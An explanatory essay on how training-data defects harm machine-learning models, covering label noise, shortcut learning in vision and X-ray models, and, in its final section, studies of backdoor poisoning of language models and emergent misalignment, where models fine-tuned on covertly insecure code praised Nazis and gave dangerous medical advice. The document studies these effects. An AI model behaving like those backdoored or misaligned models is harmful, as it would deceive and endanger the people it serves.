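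The experiments conflict on which networks are more robust. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger networks tolerated noise better. On CIFAR-10, Chan and colleagues found that deeper networks lost more of their original accuracy to wrong labels and missing images than shallower ones. They suspect the deeper networks fitted the faulty data too closely. Rolnick's group kept all its clean examples and tuned the learning rate, which could explain the disagreement, but nobody has run an experiment to settle it.

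The follow-up study also combined faults. Mislabelling with removal did about as much damage as mislabelling alone, and removal with repetition did about as much as repetition alone. If the effects simply added up, the combinations should have done more damage. But the added fault may have been too mild to detect given the variation between runs, so this is only weak evidence against separability.

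### Fifteen algorithms on tables of records

All of these experiments used images. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) used tables, in which each row is a record such as a bank customer. They degraded six properties of the data one at a time and tested fifteen algorithms, five each for sorting records into classes, predicting a number and finding groups. The study later appeared in a journal as Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025), *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*. The results below are from the 2022 version.

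For sorting into classes, they used three datasets and measured the F1 score, which they averaged over the classes so that a model can't do well just by always naming the most common one. With faults in the training data only, the results were roughly these:

| Deviation in the training data | Typical effect on F1 | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | With up to 20% wrong, a loss of no more than 10% for most algorithms | Two algorithms varied widely from run to run |
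| Missing values | Surprisingly small decline | One algorithm collapsed on one dataset once more than half the values were missing |
| Exact duplicates | Almost none | A neural network on a dataset of 1,000 records, with only 5% pollution |
| Several names for the same thing ("New York", "NYC") | Small | A clearer decline for some algorithms when each value had just two names |
| Wrong values in the other columns | Small at first, then steep | A neural network lost over 10% after a small amount of noise |

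The label results agree with the theory on the limit of (K − 1)/K wrong labels. Once the training data reached that limit, with a share of correct labels of 1/K or lower, every algorithm did worse than guessing in proportion to the class sizes. Before that point, performance fell almost linearly on two of the three datasets, so the loss was roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels. On the third, two of the simpler algorithms lost little performance until about half the labels were wrong, then dropped steeply.

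The harm from missing values depends partly on circumstances outside the training set. Budach and colleagues found that classification suffered little when values were missing only from the training data. When they trained on complete records and removed values from the test records, performance fell faster and ended up below that of a model that always names the most common class. The damage was smaller when values were missing from both. In tasks where the model predicts a number, missing values did heavy damage in every arrangement. A worksheet row that reads "values missing, accuracy falls" is therefore too vague to be much use, because the team would also need to know whether the same values will be missing when the system is in service.

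One deviation even improved the results. Budach and colleagues started from a training set with equal numbers of each class and gradually shifted it towards the class that was more common in reality. A team that had stated it wanted equal classes would have recorded this shift as a defect, but most algorithms got better up to a point because the training data came to resemble the test data.

### Memorised errors and lost confidence

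The vote count assumes that a model learns the majority label among similar images. A large network can instead memorise individual examples, including mislabelled ones. According to earlier work that Priebe and colleagues describe, correctly labelled examples dominate the weight changes early in training, and mislabelled examples dominate later. The harm from label noise can therefore depend on when the developers stop training.

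In their follow-up study, Chan and colleagues used 5,863 chest X-rays of children, each checked by two physicians, to train and test a 50-layer network that recognised pneumonia. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 55% when they switched 10% of the training labels at random and retrained it. Ten percent is well below the theoretical limit of 50% wrong labels for two classes, but that limit assumes unlimited data, and this training set had only about 5,200 images.

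The same faulty labels did far less harm under a slightly different procedure. In label smoothing, developers replace a label that means "certainly pneumonia" with one that means "very probably pneumonia", so the network fits each label less exactly. With this change, the network misclassified only 5% of the X-rays that the fault-free network had classified correctly. Without it, the figure must have been at least 39%, given the fall in accuracy from 90% to 55%. A vote among five different networks also reduced the figure to 5%. The data were identical in each case, so the premise of determination fails badly here. In *Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data*, Chan also recommends voting among several networks, after experiments on four datasets.

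Even random noise can corrupt what a model learns about rare scenes. Suppose 20% of the labels are switched at random between two classes. If the training set contains 50 images of some kind of scene, the correct labels will almost certainly be in the majority. If it contains only five, there is about a 6% chance that three or more are wrong, so among a thousand such kinds of scene, around 58 would have mostly wrong labels. A network also learns from other kinds of scene, so it won't fail on all 58, but even if it did, its average accuracy would barely change.

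Label noise can also leave a model accurate but much less confident. The usual loss function for classification is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the labels it sees. In the MNIST experiment, a network that fitted the noisy labels perfectly would choose the right digit each time but be almost completely unsure of it. Shown a clear 7, it would assign a probability of 10.9% to 7 and 9.9% to every other digit.

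Label noise could make a carmaker's pedestrian detector unsafe without making it less accurate. If 20% of the labels are switched at random in both directions, a perfectly fitted detector assigns a probability of 80% to a pedestrian in full view. It still chooses between "pedestrian" and "background" as well as before. But if the engineers have set the vehicle to brake only above 90%, to avoid braking for shadows, it will never brake for anyone. A team that checked only accuracy would conclude that the labelling errors were harmless.

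### Wrong labels in the test data

All of these measurements require a test set with correct labels, but real test sets often contain errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that an average of 3.3% of the labels in the test sets they examined were wrong. Budach and colleagues report that Northcutt's team also found that a small increase in such errors could change which model ranked best, and could favour a needlessly complex one.

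Wrong test labels don't harm a model, but they can make developers misjudge it. Budach and colleagues trained models on clean data and corrupted only the test labels. An extra 20% of wrong test labels made the models look up to about 10% worse than they were, enough in some cases for a developer to discard a good one.

That error is at least on the cautious side. A more dangerous error can occur when the test data contain the same structured errors as the training data, which is likely if the same annotators labelled both. Suppose the carmaker's test set has 20,000 images, of which 200 show wheelchair users, and the annotators have marked 120 of those as background. A detector that misses every wheelchair user would match 120 of the 200 labels, while an otherwise identical detector that finds them all would match only 80. The team would pick the dangerous detector because it scores 0.2 percentage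 points higher on the full test set.

When Budach and colleagues corrupted the training and test labels together, scores fell at first, as expected, but past a certain level of corruption they rose again for every algorithm and on every dataset. Presumably the models were learning the errors, and their predictions were scored as correct when they matched similar errors in the test labels.

Error rates this high occur in practice. Chan and colleagues cite an audit that found 20% of the labels wrong in a sample from a large public collection of chest X-rays. In a popular dataset for self-driving cars, 33% of the images had wrong or missing labels. The carmaker's safeguard for row (a), in which a second annotator checks a sample, would give a fairly good estimate of the overall error rate. But it would be less likely to reveal a pattern in the errors, especially if both annotators work from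 the same incomplete instructions.

### Random rewards for language models

Language model developers have encountered a similar puzzle with rewards. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, the model answers a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward serves as the label, so giving rewards regardless of the answer is a very large defect.

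*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on a standard mathematics test. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers often had little or no effect on models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

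The vote count can't explain this, since a random reward doesn't favour the correct answer even slightly. Shao's group suggests that training strengthened habits the model already had. Qwen often reasons by writing code, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90% after training.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute what the gains from random rewards mean. They found that the Qwen model could often complete the test's questions word for word when given only the first part, which suggests that it had seen them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. On this account, much of the gain came from better recall of familiar problems, and the defect looked harmless because the test was contaminated.

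The two explanations are compatible, because recalling a memorised answer is also a habit that training could strengthen. Under both, a worksheet row for "rewards assigned at random" would have needed one consequence for Qwen and another for Llama, and the developers could not have filled in either without knowing what each model had learned from its earlier training data.

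## Small biases with large effects: shortcut learning

The carmaker's team ranked last row (c), in which nearly every pedestrian image also shows crossing stripes. The label-noise experiments gave one reason to distrust that ranking, since some very large defects did little damage. Row (c) gives another, because even a small defect can do a lot of damage if a shift of a few percentage points in a correlation makes a detector react to the stripes instead of people. Its test score may well go up when this happens.

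### Correct labels, wrong rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the positions varied, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, and so does counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller, so the pictures alone could not determine which rule was intended.

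The link between position and shape is a spurious correlation in the data. A shortcut is a trained model's reliance on such a correlation, and models trained on the same data may not all rely on it. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of an image, could not have used position here.

A spurious correlation differs from label noise because every label can be right. It's easier to confuse with under-representation, a shortage of some kind of example. Suppose the carmaker could choose between two datasets:

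| Images | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, with stripes | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Pedestrian, no stripes | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Background, with stripes | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Background, no stripes | 5,000 | 95,000 |

Both datasets contain the same 100,000 pedestrian images. In dataset A, scenes away from crossings are scarce, but stripes don't predict the label. In dataset B, half of all images lack stripes, so neither kind of scene is scarce overall, but a detector that looked only for stripes would be right 95% of the time. The team's safeguard for row (c) is to review a sample of images, but reviewers who looked only at pedestrian images could not tell the datasets apart, because they differ only in their background images.

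### A switch at 90 per cent

A small calculation shows how sudden the effect can be. Suppose half the images show pedestrians, and the detector can use two cues. The outline of a person agrees with the label in 90% of images, with exceptions such as when a van hides the person or a poster has the outline of one. The stripes agree with the label in a fraction q of images. Among images with the same label, the two cues are independent.

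The best possible rule adds up the evidence from each cue as log-odds:

ln [ P(pedestrian) / P ] = ± ln 9 ± ln( q / (1 − q) )

A cue gets a plus sign if it points to a pedestrian and a minus sign if it points to background. The outline contributes ln 9 because it is right nine times for every time it is wrong. When the cues disagree, the prediction follows the one with the larger absolute value.

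| | Stripes agree with label in 85% | Stripes agree with label in 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the outline | ln 9 = 2.20 | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| Weight of the stripes | ln 5.67 = 1.73 | ln 19 = 2.94 |
| Cue that decides | Outline | Stripes |
| Accuracy overall | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy where stripes match the label | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy where stripes don't match | 90% | 0% |

With the stronger correlation, the best rule ignores people. It misses every pedestrian away from a crossing and reports one at every empty crossing. Its overall accuracy is still five points higher, and it would also do better on held-out test data from the same collection. If stripes and pedestrians are unrelated on the road, this detector is right half the time, while the detector it beat in testing is right 90% of the time.

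The detector switches cues at q = 90%, where the two cues are equally reliable. Raising q from 50% to 89% does not change the detector's decisions. A further rise to 91%, which involves 4,000 of the carmaker's 200,000 images, cuts accuracy on the mismatched images from 90% to zero. The proportion premise therefore holds only in the weak sense that harm never falls as the defect grows, which does not help a team set a limit.

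The example somewhat exaggerates the switch. For a pedestrian in plain view with no stripes nearby, raising q from 89% to 91% lowers the probability the rule assigns to "pedestrian" only from 53% to 47%, but the decision changes because 50% lies in between. In real images the evidence from the outline also varies. The outline of a person in full view might favor "pedestrian" by a thousand to one, and a stripe cue with odds of 19 to one would not outweigh that. The harm would then fall on people who are hard to see, and on more of them as the correlation strengthened. It would spread fastest near the top of the range, because the cue's odds are 19 to one when it is right 95% of the time, 99 to one at 99%, and 999 to one at 99.9%.

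### Waterbirds on land

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The team cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenery, putting 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. The team then trained a standard 50-layer image network to tell the two kinds of bird apart and measured its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and scenery it handled worst.

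| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| A single pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The bottom row comes close to the zero in the constructed example. The averages barely reflect the problem because each group is weighted by its share of the training data. Even misclassifying every waterbird on land would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

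All three rows come from the same data, so they also count against the determination premise. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, and some of what it had learned from them carried over to new images. After one pass, it classified only 7% of the worst group correctly, even among the training images. This is a problem for developers who also have to deal with label noise, because stopping early limits the influence of mislabelled examples but could make the shortcut much worse on a dataset like Waterbirds.

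The same pattern appears beyond the pasted bird images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in a large collection of celebrity photographs, where few of the men are blond. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. A language model that classified whether two sentences contradict each other had an average accuracy of 82.5%, and 65.7% on its worst group. In its training data, words such as "never" and "nothing" were strongly associated with contradiction.

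In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) varied how often the scenery matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the two matched half the time, 73.8% when they matched 95% of the time, and 38.4% when they always matched. Accuracy fell as the match rate rose, as the proportion premise predicts, but it fell 18 points between 50% and 95% and another 35 points between 95% and 100%. Three settings are too few to establish the shape of the relationship, though they fit the idea that the danger is concentrated near the top of the range.

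They also tested the obvious remedy of removing the unintended material. They trained a network on birds against plain grey and tested it on the ordinary images. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, hardly better than when the network was trained on the biased scenery. A network that has never seen scenery has had no chance to learn that it is irrelevant. If a HAZOP team had recorded the landscape under "as well as" and deleted it, most of the hazard would have remained.

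### Pneumonia, or the hospital where the X-ray was taken

In medical data, the correlation can arise unintentionally. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from Indiana University's network as an outside test. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

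They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the two sets combined because many of the comparisons there were between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at the NIH, which a model can rank correctly from the hospital alone. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

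A separate network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an image came from in more than 99.9% of cases. It often used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then ran an experiment similar to data-fault injection. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

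| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When trained on the balanced set, the network did about equally well on the internal and Indiana test data. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal score rose and a gap opened between it and the Indiana score. The Indiana score also seems to fall, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the well-supported result is the gap. This is a problem for anyone who relies on internal testing, because the most imbalanced dataset produced the highest internal score.

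During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks on data with an even stronger link between image source and diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

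To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays. In one pair of images, one positive for COVID-19 and one negative, they swapped the left/right markers. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image also raised the predicted odds, presumably because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

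Two of their other results bear on what a team could have foreseen. They expected data from a single region of Spain to be safer, but networks trained on those data had the same problem. Much simpler models had it too, so in this case the hazard seemed to follow from the data regardless of the model, consistent with the determination premise. Perhaps almost any model will rely on a correlation that is nearly perfect and easy to use.

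### Three marked images in 50,000

In the examples so far, the spurious correlation appeared in most of the dataset. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how few examples are enough for a network to learn one. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in the corner or faint static over the whole picture, to a handful of training images from one class. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose appreciably.

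For the strongest static pattern, one to three marked images in a training set of 50,000 or 60,000 were enough for the model to link the pattern to a class. Small, localised patterns generally had a weaker effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so the usual test would not have revealed the link. When the researchers added the pattern to test images from the other classes, accuracy began to drop further once the training set contained between 10 and 100 marked examples.

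A carmaker is unlikely to collect a pattern of artificial static by accident, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with natural surroundings, using photographs of 60 kinds of object in settings such as autumn, rock and water. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few images of it that all showed the same kind of object. Ten such images had a significant effect in five of nine trials. The effect is real but unreliable, and nobody could use a worksheet to predict which trials would show it.

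The locality premise is only partly true. If the ten images show aeroplanes in autumn, the detector makes errors on bears and other objects in autumn. The errors stay within the setting but affect objects that the defective images don't show. An engineer who noticed the detector mistaking bears for aeroplanes would probably examine the training images of bears first and find nothing wrong with them.

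Two standard precautions, penalising large weights and adding random noise to the inputs, weakened the learned link without much loss of accuracy, but neither removed it completely.

### Why simple features win

In the constructed example, the detector used the stripes because they were the more reliable cue. Networks also favour some cues because they are easier to learn, even though they are no more reliable than the alternatives.

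A model with two weights shows why. Each example has two features that both predict the label perfectly, but one is three times as strong. The features are 3 and 1 for a pedestrian, and −3 and −1 for background. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive output means "pedestrian". Training starts with both weights at zero, and each step changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so w₁ is always three times w₂. The strong feature therefore contributes 3 × 3 = 9 to the output for every 1 × 1 = 1 from the weak one. If the two disagree on a new image, the strong feature determines the prediction, although both were equally reliable in the training data.

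Training also slows down once the model can label most examples using an easy feature. With the usual loss function, an example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. An example that the model gets right with 99% probability has a fiftieth of the influence of one at 50%. Once the model can use the stripes to label most images that confidently, the images have little influence left to teach it what people look like, which is slower to learn. In a real network, a feature's strength only roughly indicates how easily the layers can compute it, but the same thing seems to happen.

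Kirichenko and colleagues repeated an earlier group's demonstration of this preference. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognize, such as a car or a truck. When both halves matched the label in every training image, the network relied on the digit alone and got 0% right on its worst group, images in which the halves disagreed. When the digit matched in only 99% of the images, the network learned the harder half well. That fits the calculation with the stripes, since the harder half is the more reliable cue at 99%, while at 100% the two are equally reliable and the network uses the easier one.

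So the carmaker can't even be sure where the switch happens. The best rule changes at 90% in the constructed example, but a real network might change earlier if stripes are easier for it to learn than people are, and the team can't tell from the dataset how hard a feature is to learn.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right feature. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test images with plain grey, networks trained on biased data scored about 94% on their worst group, including one trained only on birds in their usual surroundings. These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they had probably already learned features useful for recognizing birds, but the researchers found similar results on other datasets without ImageNet pretraining.

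The network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer adds these up, giving each a weight. On Waterbirds, the output for an image was close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the scenery alone, as in the constructed example, but the scenery had too large a weight. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small set in which bird and scenery were unrelated. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

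Sagawa and colleagues had earlier changed the training objective to minimise the loss of whichever group was currently doing worst, rather than the average loss. With a strong penalty on large weights or a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached about 85%. Without either, it reached only 76.9%, because the network could fit every training image perfectly, leaving nothing to improve for any group.

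These results are good news for anyone repairing a detector. They are also further evidence against determination, since most of the hazard went away while the defect stayed in the training data. But last-layer retraining could not get a network to recognize cars and trucks well when the digit above them matched the label every time. Image networks also tend to judge objects by texture instead of shape, and retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34% at best, whereas training a whole network on images without the usual textures raised it to 81%.

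Both remedies also require developers to know which group each image belongs to. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) examined what happens when they know this for only some of the images.

The paper reports that ordinary training got 60% of the minority images in Waterbirds right, and worst-group training with full knowledge of the groups got 83%. With partial knowledge, worst-group training got only about 44%, worse than ordinary training. A modified method raised this to about 65%.

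Knowing the groups may not be enough either if their composition changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested established remedies after altering the minority group, for example by changing its mix of bird species. Most of the remedies lost much of their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and last-layer retraining degraded substantially on a dataset of coloured digits. The paper's own method held up much better, but it also relies on predefined groups.

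More detailed labels may reduce shortcut learning even when nobody has identified the shortcut. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), networks trained with one label per chest X-ray were prone to shortcuts, and finer annotations improved diagnosis, especially on external data. For the carmaker, that might mean outlining each pedestrian instead of labelling the whole image section.

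### Data that meet every written requirement

Row (c) counts as a deviation only because the carmaker's team had written that pedestrians should appear at kerbs and between parked cars as well as at crossings. It is easy to construct a dataset that satisfies the whole of the stated intent and is still dangerous. Suppose every label is correct, pedestrians appear in all the right places, and exactly three in ten images come from night driving. The night images, however, are distributed like this:

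| | Pedestrian | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 97,000 | 43,000 |
| Night | 3,000 | 57,000 |

The dataset passes the safeguard for row (b), a count of images by time of day, because it has the required 60,000 night images. But a dark image is now 19 times as likely to show background as a pedestrian, so darkness is as strong evidence against a pedestrian as missing stripes were in the constructed example. If the visible outline favours "pedestrian" by nine to one, the best rule gives "pedestrian" a probability of only 32%, and the vehicle doesn't brake. The hazard in row (b) therefore occurs without the deviation listed there.

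The team could add a requirement that time of day and label must be unrelated, and the guidewords could then be applied to it. It would need a similar requirement for every other property a network might use, and the radiograph studies suggest that people are poor at listing these properties. Within Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The two groups of patients also had different rates of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand, after a network had told the departments apart without error.

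Automated checks can also miss shortcuts they don't test for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each test a dataset for one named property. If such a model can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, the property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 images, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that collecting more data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning, so it cannot replace these checks.

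Testing at a new site catches some of what the checks miss, but a shortcut can work there too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, do well at every hospital, and miss untreated patients. DeGrave and colleagues likewise found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help them predict COVID-19 wherever men and women had different infection rates.

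Requiring a property to be unrelated to the label is not always right, either. Pedestrians are more common at crossings, so a dataset that removed this correlation would misrepresent the city. Geirhos and colleagues observe that many opportunities for shortcuts come from natural relationships of this kind, such as cows standing on grass. Whether the correlation is a defect depends on how the developers want the detector to behave when a person steps out somewhere unusual. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

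A defender of the coverage premise could answer that the intent was incomplete. If the team had written down everything it wanted, each of these correlations would have been a deviation, and every hazard would trace back to one. That is true, but it makes the premise true by definition. The team has to fill in its worksheet before training, and Zech's group could have written the requirement about reversed X-rays only after seeing what the network had learned.

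## A few examples that change behaviour far from their subject

Engineers often grade a defect by its share of the data, as with a limit of 2% wrong labels or the carmaker's target of three night images in ten. In setting such limits, they assume that correct data dilute the defect, and in testing they usually assume that any harm stays within the defect's subject. Researchers have tested both assumptions on language models, using much smaller defects than the carmaker's, and found harm much further from its source.

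### Count or share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and their training texts ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each text included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase (the trigger). The intended behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger.

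The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable the model's text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Under a limit based on share, the largest model's data would have counted as over 20 times cleaner than the smallest's, although its backdoor was about as strong.

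Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The vote count from the label-noise experiments helps to explain this. A document without the trigger says nothing about what should follow the trigger, so clean text can't outvote the poisoned documents. If n defective examples and m correct ones contain the same cue, the share that matters is

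n / (n + m)

The formula doesn't include the size of the whole dataset. For the backdoor, m is zero and the share is 100%, however much other text the model is trained on. The carmaker's wrong labels for wheelchair users were similar, since they were rare in the whole dataset but a majority in their own group. The formula can't explain why 100 documents were too few. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text before it learns the behaviour.

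The poisoned share of a dataset should matter more when clean data also bear on the behaviour, because the amount of relevant clean data then grows with the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined whether planted text could make models prefer one named entity over another. A small model with 65 million weights chose the favoured entity 55.3% of the time after clean training. Poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens raised this by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in the share therefore increased the effect by much less than tenfold. A larger share of one corpus also means more poisoned tokens, so these figures alone don't show whether the share or the count matters.

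A general loss of quality involves no special cue, and the natural measure is the poisoned share of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates that share to performance on ordinary text, but the exponent depends on the model's size and how long it has trained, so there is still no fixed conversion from share to harm.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen the poison's effect. In its experiments, the poisoned data made a model answer in German, and the clean examples were number sequences. Mixing general instruction data into the clean sequences lowered the rate of German answers, and replacing the sequences entirely with instruction data lowered it to zero.

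The constant count has limits too. Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple backdoors, and they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that they do. It tested backdoors that make a model with 4 billion weights take unwanted actions. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, it worked on 20%. Each setting had only one training run, but 250 poisoned documents is clearly not a safe limit or a danger level for every behaviour.

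Reviewing a random sample of the data is unlikely to catch defects this rare. If all documents were about equally long, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents from the largest model's training text would have about a 1 in 60 chance of seeing a poisoned one.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The harm from a backdoor is confined to inputs with the trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a defect whose harm spread much further, in work later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes the users had not asked for.

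The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" covers answers that show an intent to harm people or that promote illegal or unethical acts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

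*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the experiment on four large models. GPT-4o scored their answers to the same eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
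| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning in general. The insecure code lowered scores much more in all four models.

Betley's team ran a more informative control that kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. The code can't have been the whole defect, because it was identical in both datasets. The defect lay in the relation between the request and the answer, since planting a security hole without telling the user is different from supplying insecure code on request. A reviewer who read only the answers could not have told the harmful dataset from the apparently harmless one.

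Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), some of whom wrote the original study, correct this result in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misalignment with ordinary questions. When they put the same questions into a prompt that mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Under the same prompt, the rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o and near zero for GPT-4.1 trained on secure code. The educational request therefore removed most of the effect, but some remained in GPT-4.1 that the ordinary questions did not reveal.

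*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already reported that such models showed some misalignment after a short prompt about teaching cybersecurity. It also found that they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. Changing the requests had a large effect on misalignment, the harm furthest from the defect, but little effect on insecure code, the harm closest to it.

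The framing of examples can affect a model's behaviour even without retraining. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put examples of risky financial or sports advice into a model's prompt, varied how they were framed, and then asked about other subjects. It concludes that harmful content alone is not enough to cause broad misalignment, and that the framing influences the effect.

### How much bad code is too much?

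In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a safe proportion of bad training data by varying how many of a dataset's 6,000 examples were bad. Mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, while for subtly wrong health advice 25% was enough. A team could easily conclude from the code result that a dataset with 20% insecure code was safe.

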